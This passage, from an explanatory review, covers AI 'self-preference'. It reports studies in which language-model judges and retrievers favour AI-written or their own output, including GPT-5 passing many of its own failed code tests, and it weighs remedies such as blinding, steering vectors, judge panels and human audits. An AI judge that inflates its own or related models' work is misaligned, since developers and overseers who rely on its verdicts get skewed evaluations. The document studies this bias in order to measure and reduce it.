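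This matters because AI assistants often reword a user's question before they search, so people who wrote for human readers could lose an advantage they were unaware of.

### Assistants that choose their sources

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Perplexity searches the web, chooses which results to use and writes an answer from them. A preference for AI text could affect each of these steps.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI assistants cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the 26,266 different pages the assistants cited. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

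The true shares are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. The total used to calculate ChatGPT's percentage also appears to include pages that the researchers couldn't read, which would lower the result.

These figures show that assistants cite AI-written pages, but don't show that assistants prefer them. If 16% of the useful pages on a subject are AI-written, about 16% of an impartial assistant's citations would be to AI-written pages. To show a preference, researchers would need to know which other pages each assistant could have chosen. The 25 most-cited sites, which included Wikipedia and many government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages.

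Experiments on how models use the documents they find have given conflicting results. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models favoured AI-written material even when it was wrong, and another in which factual accuracy mattered more than authorship. Its own experiments used AI models and other methods to rewrite or shorten documents before a model answered from them. When the methods kept similar amounts of the information needed for the answer, accuracy depended little on whether an AI had done the rewriting, or whether that AI came from the same family as the answering model. This is reassuring about accuracy, but an assistant could still favour one of two equally accurate sources.

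Druck and Smith (2026) tested directly whether models favour their own text. In *RAG Collapse*, they report that models cited articles based on their own answers more often than other sources. Both work for Graphite, a marketing firm, so independent researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it. They would need to compare each article with one that another model wrote from the same answer. Otherwise, a model might cite its own article simply because the article answers the question directly.

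### Can AI pages crowd out human ones?

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated a growing number of AI-written pages on the web. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles by combining those pages. It was prompted to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords. They added one article per round, so after 20 rounds two thirds of the pages were AI-written.

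| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, GPT-5-nano as ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

By the last round, an AI-written page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 20% for a human-written one. More than 80% of the pages cited in the answers were AI-written. But the answers' accuracy stayed at roughly 68% to 70%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the change.

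Some of this preference was warranted, since 67% of the AI articles contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. The keywords probably helped too. BM25 usually favours human text, but here it promoted AI pages almost as strongly as GPT-5-nano did. The result shows what happens when someone uses AI to write pages that are meant to rank well, which is a realistic case, but it doesn't isolate source bias.

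Yu and colleagues also tested misleading AI pages. GPT-5-nano wrote imitation clickbait with false names and numbers in otherwise fluent prose. When these pages made up two thirds of the total, BM25 gave them 19% of the top ten places, but GPT-5-nano as a ranker gave them less than 0.1%, even though it had written them. It can't have ranked on accuracy alone, because 38% of the misleading pages still contained the right answer. It may have reacted to the clickbait style.

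In both simulations, the researchers set the number of AI pages in advance, so the rankings had no effect on what anyone published next. In a true feedback loop, authors would respond to the rankings. Suppose each round's new pages replace the old ones, with AI and human pages in proportion to the exposure each kind received. If an AI page gets twice as much exposure as a human page, the AI share would rise from 20% to 50% after two rounds and 80% after four. With an advantage of only 10%, it would take about 15 rounds to reach 50%.

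Real authors may not behave this way. Some write for a small audience or as part of a job, and AI pages may multiply simply because they are cheap to produce. Retraining could add to the effect, since Contriever came to favour AI text after being trained on AI rewrites. However, no experiment here combined rankings, authors' responses and retraining.

### Feeds, moderation and fact-checks

Social platforms rank posts largely by predicting what each user will click, watch or share. A biased ranking system would show AI-written posts to more people than human posts that users would like just as much. Human writers who earn money from their posts would lose income as well as readers. If the platform's owner also sells an AI model, the system could favour posts made with that model.

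The evidence on feeds is indirect. Huang, Bi and colleagues cite studies that found source bias in recommender systems, and Xion and Nejdl cite others that found a similar preference in image and video search. But feeds also adjust to what users click, so if people prefer human text, as they did for product descriptions in *AI-AI Bias*, AI posts should move down.

An AI moderator that favors AI-written text could remove harmless human posts because of slang or spelling mistakes, and leave up harmful posts that a model has phrased politely. The search experiments provide little evidence about this, because a moderator checks a post against a rule instead of ranking it by relevance. A moderator could even be biased against AI-written text, if it learned to catch spam and treats AI-like wording as a warning sign.

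The European Union's Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to report how they automate moderation and how often their systems may be wrong. It doesn't require separate error rates for human and AI-written posts, so a platform could comply without revealing whether its system favors AI-written posts. Researchers could test for this bias by preparing human and AI-written versions of the same posts and comparing how often a system removes each.

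Automated fact-checking begins with a search for evidence, and there is some direct data on this step. Three of the collections that Huang, Bi and colleagues used contain claims to check: general claims in FEVER, climate claims in Climate-FEVER and scientific claims in SciFact. All five retrievers with relevance training leaned towards AI text on all three, with scores from −0.010 to −0.314. The AI passages were meant to keep the meaning of the originals, so choosing them should rarely have changed a verdict. The risk is greater when an AI page adds an error, or when several AI pages repeat one source and a fact-checker counts them as independent confirmation.

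The model that gives the verdict may also accept a false claim because it would have made the same mistake. GPT-5's leniency towards its own faulty code makes this plausible, but checking code is very different from checking news. Some platforms leave the verdict to people. In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts, but users with different viewpoints still decide which notes are shown.

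| Harm | How well established | Basis and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools rank AI rewrites above equally relevant human text | Shown in experiments | Dai and colleagues and Huang, Bi and colleagues found it in retrievers with relevance training; other retrievers often favour human text |
| Assistants give users answers based on AI-written pages | Shown for citations, but not as a preference | Allaham and Diakopoulos found such pages among the sources of all four assistants; the pages may still be accurate |
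| AI pages push human pages out of the top results | Simulated | Yu and colleagues used pages written to rank well, which were also more often correct |
| Misleading AI pages reach the top results | Simulated | Word matching let them through; the AI ranker blocked nearly all of them |
| Human authors lose readers and publish less, which leaves more room for AI text | Only argued | The simulation didn't include authors' responses |
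| Feeds give AI-written posts an unfair advantage | Mostly argued | Studies of recommender systems point this way, but users' reactions may correct it |
| Moderation treats human posts more harshly than AI-written ones | Only argued | The search experiments don't test it, and the bias could run the other way |
| Fact-checkers accept a model's own errors or count copies as independent evidence | Only argued | Experiments show bias in the search for evidence, not in the final verdict |

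## Can a judge be made less partial?

A developer who has to rely on a biased judge can change what the judge sees, how it reaches its verdict, or the model itself. Prompt changes are easy to make and work with any model. Changing the model's parameters or internal activity is harder, and developers usually can't do it with commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, and several of their remedies corrected bad verdicts but also spoiled good ones.

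### Hiding who wrote the answer

The easiest remedy is to leave the author's name out of the prompt. If the judge wrote one of the answers earlier in the conversation, the developer also needs to start a new conversation. These steps remove the effect of labels, which Chae and colleagues found in all ten judges they tested.

Hiding the author from the judge can't remove a bias that researchers measured in blind tests. Roytburg and colleagues never told the judge who had written which answer, and they still found excess self-preference. GPT-5 wasn't told either when it passed so many of its own failed tests.

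It is hard to say how much labels add to self-preference when a judge compares ordinary prose. Barzdukas and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of news summaries with and without labels, but in the labelled prompt they also told the judge to consider its own writing preferences. That instruction might lead the judge to choose its own summary more often even if the label had no effect.

### Rewording the answers

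A blind judge may still recognise its own phrasing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise that phrasing by replacing words with synonyms, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. Changing only two words significantly reduced the judges' ability to recognise their own answers, especially among the stronger models. After synonym replacement, the judges also chose the correct answer over their own more often. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the p-value doesn't show its size.

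Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with authorship. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced this set-up on a reading-comprehension test, without the synonyms, two of the three judges showed no favouritism. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a probability 7.6 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. Synonyms can't remove favouritism from a judge that has none, so if it still votes for its own wrong answers less often after the change, the new words may have made those answers read a little worse. A researcher could check this by swapping words in other models' wrong answers too and seeing whether votes for those answers fall by the same amount.

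More thorough rewording could bring the bias back, for two reasons. A paraphrase keeps the answer's conclusion, so a judge that made a mistake once will often agree with it again in different words. The model that does the rewording also has its own style, so if it is the judge or a closely related model, both answers may end up sounding like the judge.

Familiar wording is also only part of the problem. Pombal and colleagues took the texts graded by nine openly available judges and sorted them into four groups by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the judge. Even in the most familiar group, the judges were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failed code tests as those of unrelated models. On the medical conversations, the ratio was 1.03, so there was little self-preference left to remove. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own texts to be informative.

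Rewording can also damage the answers. In the egg example, replacing "boils" with "simmers" would start the ten minutes too early, making a correct answer slightly wrong. And if the developer wants to know which answer is clearer or better written, a paraphrase removes part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

### Five choices instead of one

Yang and colleagues changed the question they gave the judge, not the answers. The judge chose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. They hoped to prevent a halo effect, in which one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, makes everything else about an answer look better. A judge may rely less on layout when it has to choose which answer is more accurate.

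Yang and colleagues tested this on the four models with the strongest self-preference among the 20 they studied, using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of this came from one model. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, still just above their 0.08 threshold for a biased judge. Bias in the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3) must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% average. That is a fall of 0.02 to 0.035, compared with a typical standard error of about 0.022 for a single estimate. They report that all four reductions were statistically significant.

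The measure could also fall without the judge becoming any fairer, because it counts only votes that stay the same in both orders. Suppose the new format only made LongCat less consistent, so that half of these votes no longer counted. Its rate of choosing itself would fall from 74.1% to about 37% and its baseline from 43.4% to about 22%, so the measured bias would halve. But LongCat would still favour itself as much as before in its consistent verdicts.

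Yang and colleagues say that the judges could still identify the better answer about as well as before, but they give no figures. They checked this on pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality. A judge could pass such an easy test and still have become less consistent on answers of similar quality.

Counting the five choices equally can also let a wrong answer beat a correct one. Suppose one answer explains clearly, logically and in detail how to boil an egg for a firm yolk, but gives the time as three minutes. Another says "ten minutes" and little else. The first could lose on accuracy but win on relevance, depth, logic and clarity, and so win four to one. A developer could prevent this by requiring the winner to be at least as accurate as the loser, though nobody has tested how that would affect self-preference.

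The remedy only requires a new prompt, so a developer can try it on any model, but each verdict costs more. Yang and colleagues tested it only on judges that favoured themselves, and didn't report whether it also helps judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked its own answers down.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Another remedy is to have the judge write out its reasoning before it chooses. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference, according to Roytburg and colleagues, who repeated the test with other models' losing answers as a control. The table shows the excess that remained for the judge's own answers, in percentage points, first without reasoning and then with it.

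| Judge | Mathematics | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

On the factual questions, the excess, which is the better measure of favouritism, fell for all five judges. Roytburg and colleagues call the results inconsistent and say that self-preference rose on these questions, but that is true only of the uncorrected figures for four of the judges. Llama-3.1-8B had judged its own wrong answers fairly, so the fall in its excess made it worse, leaving it harsher on them than on other models'. In mathematics, the average excess rose from about 2 points to 8.5.

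Reasoning can also make a judge fairer but less accurate. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 60.0% without reasoning and 69.6% with it. For other models' wrong answers, the figure rose from 47.1% to 59.3%. The gap narrowed from 12.9 to 10.3 percentage points, but the judge accepted more wrong answers, both its own and other models'.

These comparisons are rough because the two tests used very different numbers of cases. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on the factual questions comes from 58 cases without reasoning and 591 with it.

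Mathematics might have differed because a judge that reasons through a problem can repeat its own earlier mistake. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so other models will often have chosen the same one, and the judge will accept their answers too. Mathematics problems allow many different wrong answers, so the repeated mistake usually favours only the judge's own solution.

More reasoning didn't help commercial models either. Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether answers followed simple instructions, and varied how much it reasoned first. Its self-preference ratio was 1.71 at the low setting, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but GPT-5 failed so few of these instructions that the true ratio at each setting could be well below 1 or above 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose when it reasoned, and it also became more lenient towards the other Claude model in the test.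 At the default setting, it was 1.10 times as likely to wrongly pass that model's failures as those of unrelated models. With a set amount of reasoning, it was 1.40 to 1.53 times as likely.

Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain themselves first sometimes slightly increased the bias on open-ended questions. They also tested two versions of Qwen3-235B. The one trained to reason at length had a bias of 0.124 and the ordinary one 0.090, a difference small enough to be chance. Reasoning may still be worth using when it makes a judge more accurate, as it did for Claude, but a developer can't count on it to reduce self-preference.

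### Editing the model while it judges

A language model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then changes one after another. Researchers can also change these numbers by adding a fixed list of the same length, called a steering vector, at one of the layers. The model's parameters stay the same, and removing the vector restores its usual behaviour.

Barzdukas and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles in one sentence, and Llama judged which summary was better. Three uninvolved models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) supplied the reference verdicts by majority vote. The researchers discarded a pair if a verdict changed when the summaries were reordered.

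They built steering vectors in two ways. The first is to average the model's numbers over cases where it judged fairly, do the same for cases where it was biased, and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{fair}} - \bar h_{\text{biased}}$$

While the model judges a new pair, a small multiple $m$ of this vector is added to its numbers $h$:

$$h' = h + m\,v$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 5) in the fair cases and (2, 1) in the biased ones. The vector is then (0, 4). If $m$ is 0.1, as in the main results, adding $m$ times the vector turns (2, 1) into (2, 1.4), slightly closer to the fair average.

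In the second method, a program finds the vector by repeatedly adjusting it to make the model more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary over its own when its own was worse. This method needs far fewer examples.

In one case, Llama compared its own summary of an article about Edinburgh's new trams with GPT-3.5's. Llama's summary said that Scotland's first minister had announced a judge-led inquiry into the project, and that the project began in 2003, a date that isn't in the article. GPT-3.5's summary opened with the trams finally running. Llama chose its own summary, but with a steering vector added, it chose GPT-3.5's, as the three reference models had.

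### Counting the verdicts a remedy spoils

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of Llama's unearned votes for itself, but they also reversed many of its correct verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues compared the vectors with two simpler remedies: a warning in the prompt that judges tend to prefer their own output, and fine-tuning that trained Llama to choose the same summaries as the three reference models.

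Suppose Llama casts 100 unearned votes for itself, 100 deserved votes for itself and 100 correct votes for its rival. Without any remedy, 200 of the 300 verdicts are correct. Each verdict is a choice between two summaries, so reversing one always changes whether it is correct.

| Remedy | Unearned self-votes reversed | Deserved self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
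|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 | 230 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 | 187 |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97 | 93 | 20 | 184 |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 | 200 |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23 | 78 | 83 | 62 |

When Llama isn't told who wrote each summary, the averaged vector corrects 97 verdicts but makes 110 correct ones wrong, so Llama becomes a less accurate judge. The vector seems mostly to push Llama towards the rival's summary, whether or not it is better. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vector also changes 23 correct votes for the rival's summary into votes for Llama's own. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that a single vector may not be enough to capture self-preference.

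The adjusted vector shows why it isn't enough to check how often a judge picks itself. With the authors hidden, Llama would vote for itself 106 times out of 300, very close to the 100 times it should. But it would still get 100 verdicts wrong, as many as without the vector, though about half of these errors would now favour the rival. This could improve a leaderboard, where such errors nearly cancel, but it wouldn't help someone who needs the better of two summaries.

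Taken literally, the figures for the warning mean that Llama kept every unearned vote for itself and reversed every deserved one. The pattern would make more sense if the researchers had recorded the second figure the other way round, because Llama would then have chosen its own summary almost every time. Either way, the warning corrected none of the unearned votes. In the hiring experiment, the instruction to ignore authorship worked better, especially for Llama 3.3 70B, so a prompt's effect depends on its wording, the model and the task.

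### When fine-tuning is worth it

Fine-tuning is the only remedy in the table that leaves Llama more accurate than before. It reverses about half of the unearned self-votes and relatively few of the correct verdicts. But real verdicts don't come in three equal groups. If a judge gives $U$ unearned self-votes, $D$ deserved ones and $R$ correct votes for the rival, and a remedy reverses the fractions $f_U$, $f_D$ and $f_R$ of them, then

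$$\text{net gain} = f_U U - f_D D - f_R R$$

Suppose 10 of every 100 verdicts are unearned self-votes and the other 90 are split evenly. Fine-tuning would correct about five of the 10 and spoil about nine of the 90. If the other verdicts remain evenly split, fine-tuning helps only when more than 16% of all verdicts are unearned self-votes.

The share of unearned self-votes in this experiment may have been above or below that threshold. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the reference verdicts, and their agreement rates imply that between 11% and 22% of Llama's verdicts were unearned self-votes. Fine-tuning could therefore have made Llama slightly more or slightly less accurate.

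Fine-tuning may also work less well than this result suggests. Barzdukas and colleagues write that they trained Llama on all the examples of the three kinds, so they may have tested it on verdicts it had already learned.

The human check shows a bigger problem that affects every row of the table. People agreed with the reference models on 84.7% of Llama's deserved self-votes and 90.5% of its correct votes for the rival, but on only 43.8% of its supposedly unearned self-votes. In most of those cases, people thought Llama was right to choose its own summary. By human judgment, a vector that reverses 97 such votes would correct about 42 of them and make about 55 wrong.

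If fine-tuning was equally likely to reverse a vote whether or not people agreed with it, the same rates imply that the original judge would match human choices in roughly 231 of the 300 verdicts and the fine-tuned judge in roughly 211. Fine-tuning would then have made Llama agree more often with three other models but less often with people. The human choices may have been partly a matter of taste, though, since the one-sentence summaries often differed very little.

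Barzdukas and colleagues also left out a fourth kind of verdict, in which the judge wrongly prefers its rival's answer to its own. A remedy that pushes the judge towards the rival would keep these errors and add more. Developers should therefore test a remedy on all four kinds of verdict, using reference verdicts from people or a program where possible.

Testing a remedy takes many labelled verdicts, because unearned self-votes are usually a small minority. If they make up 10% of verdicts, a sample of 300 contains only about 30. If a remedy reversed half of those, the estimated share would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled verdicts, the margin would still be about 10 points.

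## Can grading be arranged so that one judge's bias matters less?

A developer who can't make a judge fairer can still limit how much its bias affects the results by excluding the judge from some comparisons or combining its decisions with those of other judges. Developers who can measure the bias can also subtract it from the scores.

### Keeping interested judges out

The simplest rule is that no model grades its own answers. Awuni and colleagues found that even under that rule, judges favored models from their own family, so a stricter rule would also bar a model from grading other models in its family.

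Deciding which models are related is difficult. Pombal and colleagues count models as relatives if they belong to the same named family, such as the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. But they note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' output. They consider the right definition an open question. The preference-leakage experiments suggest that such hidden links affect verdicts, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check for these links.

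Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are, which doesn't require knowing their history. On multiple-choice questions, their score is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Both are calculated from the probabilities the models give each option. Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 5% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.41. If they actually agree on 65% of questions, the score is 0.40.

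Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored higher, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

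Part of a judge's bias comes from the task of grading, since a judge with a false belief will pass every model that shares it. This distorts the ranking whichever company made the models, so barring a judge from grading its own company's models doesn't make it neutral towards the rest. A developer could instead choose accurate judges whose errors least resemble those of the models they will grade.

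Barring a judge from grading some answers creates another problem when judges give scores instead of comparing pairs. If GPT-5 grades every model except itself and Claude grades GPT-5, any difference in strictness between the two judges changes only GPT-5's score. Having the same outside judges grade every answer is safer.

### Outvoting a partial judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference for judge panels, replaced GPT-4 as the judge with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.63 to 0.84. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

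This was an easy test for a panel, because the judges were given the right answer and only had to decide whether each response contained it. GPT-4's low score also depended on the prompt. On one set, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

An example shows when a vote among judges helps. Suppose models X and Y are equally good, so each deserves to win 500 of 1,000 comparisons. An impartial judge mistakenly gives 20% of each model's rightful wins to the other. A judge partial to X gives X 40% of Y's rightful wins but gives Y only 10% of X's, so on its own it reports 650 wins for X and 350 for Y.

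If the biased judge sits on a panel with two unbiased ones, its vote affects the majority only when the other two disagree. When all three judges make their errors independently, this happens in 32% of comparisons, so 32% of the bias remains in the panel's verdicts.

| Who decides | Wins reported for X and Y |
|---|---|
| One partial judge | 650 to 350 |
| One partial and two impartial judges | 548 to 452 |
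| Two partial judges with independent errors, one impartial | 605 to 395 |
| Two partial judges with identical errors, one impartial | 650 to 350 |
| Three partial judges with independent errors | 662 to 338 |

If two of the three judges are biased toward X, most of that bias remains in the panel's verdicts. If those two also make identical mistakes, the impartial judge never affects the result. If all three are biased toward X, the panel is more biased than any of its members, because voting removes more of the errors that hurt X than of the errors that help it.

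### How independent are real judges?

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 models' answers to questions about what a short text implies. Measured by how often the models made mistakes on the same questions, the 32 votes were worth only about two independent ones. The usual formula for such a figure is

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

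where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0.45, three judges are worth 1.6 independent votes and 32 are worth 2.1. No number of extra judges would take the total above 2.2.

Choosing panel members that make different mistakes can help a little. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes from the rest. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and the panels became slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The task was labelling text, not grading AI answers, so these figures don't show how much self-preference such a swap would remove.

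Using judges from different developers may help less as models improve. When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but if the pattern holds, a panel of today's strongest judges will be less independent than its mix of developers suggests.

### A panel of five families

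Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, one from each family. The table gives the ratios for failed code tests. A ratio of 1 again means no extra leniency towards the model in the first column.

| Whose code | Ratio with that model as judge | Ratio with the panel | Share of tests its code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 85% |
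| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 64% |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage but still passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as readily as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's own vote can't easily explain this, since it decides the result only when the other four judges split evenly. The panel's ratios also broadly rise with the models' programming skill. A strong model's failures are harder to spot, so some of the gap would probably remain if GPT-5 had no vote.

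Shared mistakes explain part of what remains. Pombal and colleagues looked at the tests that every model's code had failed, so any pass from a judge was an error. The judges agreed more often than chance would predict about which of these to pass, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

On IFEval, the set of simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the five changes was clearly larger than chance could produce.

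Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to including accurate judges. The regression they cite doesn't test this, because it predicts the members' average self-preference before any vote. In it, panels with more accurate members also had more self-preference on average. Competence still matters, since in the hiring experiment two weak judges may have reduced the bias mostly by adding noise.

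A panel also shows where judges disagree. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues dropped the checklist items that judges agreed on least. A developer could have a person grade those items instead, so that the test keeps its hardest parts.

When a wrong acceptance would be harmful, a panel can require unanimity. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines this rule for database queries, checking verdicts against the results of running the code. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 38% of its own faulty programs, as GPT-5 did with its failed tests, and two other judges each wrongly pass 10% of them. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 7.8% of the faulty programs and a unanimous vote accepts 0.4%. However, if each judge passes 90% of good programs, a majority vote accepts 97% of them and a unanimous vote only 73%. Unanimity also lets a single biased judge block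 a rival's good work.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate self-preference with a regression, which separates several influences on a judge's score. Slightly simplified, their model is

$$\tilde S = a + \beta S + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family} + \varepsilon$$

$\tilde S$ is the judge's score and $S$ is the average human score for the same answer. The constant $a$ allows for a strict or lenient judge, and $\beta$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. "Family" works the same way for answers by other models in the judge's family, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

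In the paper's illustration, $a$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If people score the judge's own answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge scores its own at 0.65 and the other model's at 0.40.

The real biases were much smaller, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 points apart, roughly the size of the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 0.95 on average and another model's 0.94, and its estimated self-preference is 0.02. Subtracting that lowers the judge's own average to 0.93, which puts the other model ahead.

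The correction relies on two assumptions. It treats the human score as the true quality, so if human scores are noisy and miss part of a strong model's advantage, the regression will count the missing part as self-preference. It also assumes that, apart from self-preference, people and the judge have the same preferences, for instance about length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for length and found almost no change. Replacing the human scores with those of models from other families also gave similar results, but this can't rule out a preference that all the models share.

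Subtracting a constant from the scores a judge gives its own answers corrects their average, which could put two models in the right order on a leaderboard. It doesn't correct individual verdicts, because it doesn't show which of those answers were scored too high.

### Pulling judges towards their consensus

*UDA*'s method needs no human scores. Ten models judged one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings, in which models gain or lose points after each comparison. A small neural network adjusted those points, partly according to how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same question. The researchers trained the network to move each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges.

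On 100 new questions, the correction raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can afford to run all ten would do better to average their ratings, and the correction makes more sense for judges that will later be used alone.

Closer agreement between judges also didn't always mean better ratings. When the researchers withheld information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

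Moving each judge's score towards the panel's average can make a fair judge less accurate if the other judges share a bias. Suppose one judge overrates a model by 60 points, another underrates it by 60 and a third is exactly right. Their average is correct, so moving each score halfway towards it cuts both errors to 30 and leaves the third judge's score unchanged. If two judges instead overrate the model by 60 and the third is right, the average is 40 points too high. The same step then leaves errors of 50, 50 and 20, so all three judges are wrong and the total error is still 120 points.

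*UDA* proves that the total error can't increase in a simplified version of the method, and it doesn't increase in this example. The paper also acknowledges that the method could reinforce a bias most judges share.

### Checking a sample by hand

Comparing AI judges with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, so people need to check some verdicts. To measure a judge's self-preference, a developer can draw a random sample of comparisons that include the judge's own answers and have people judge them blind. The self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answers minus how often people pick them in the same comparisons.

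The size of the sample depends on how small a tilt matters. If the judge and the people disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ comparisons, and there are no ties, the margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

The table assumes that they disagree on a fifth of comparisons. It also assumes three raters per comparison, who each take five minutes and earn $40 an hour.

| Margin of error | Comparisons needed | Hours of rating | Cost |
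|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 75 | $3,000 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 475 | $19,000 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 1,925 | $77,000 |

A small audit can therefore expose a badly biased judge but can't show which of two closely matched models is better. Suppose a judge picks its own model in 56% of 10,000 comparisons, and an audit of 1,900 finds that bias raised that figure by 4 points. The corrected win rate is 52%, give or take about two points, so the models may be tied. Using doctors or lawyers as the human raters would cost several times as much.

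The raters need checking too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues planted answers with deliberate flaws and removed raters who repeatedly missed the flaws. A more experienced team also marked 210 of the answers, and the ordinary raters agreed with it 91% of the time on average.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' diagnoses, too many for its experts to provide. Three AI judges scored all the diagnoses blind. The researchers compared the judges' scores with 300 expert scores, which they later used to calibrate the judges. The judges were consistently stricter than the experts. A single adjustment can correct that, but it would not remove any favouritism between models. If the 300 expert scores were spread evenly, each model would have only 30, too few to detect a small bias.

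Programs can easily run code, check sums and confirm that a text stays within a word limit, so the judge only has to assess qualities such as tone. A judge that does well on those checks may still favor its own work on other tasks. GPT-5, for example, showed no clear self-preference on simple instructions but a great deal on code.

### Does the law cover a preference for a writing style?

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide school admissions or assess what students have learned. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to December 2027.

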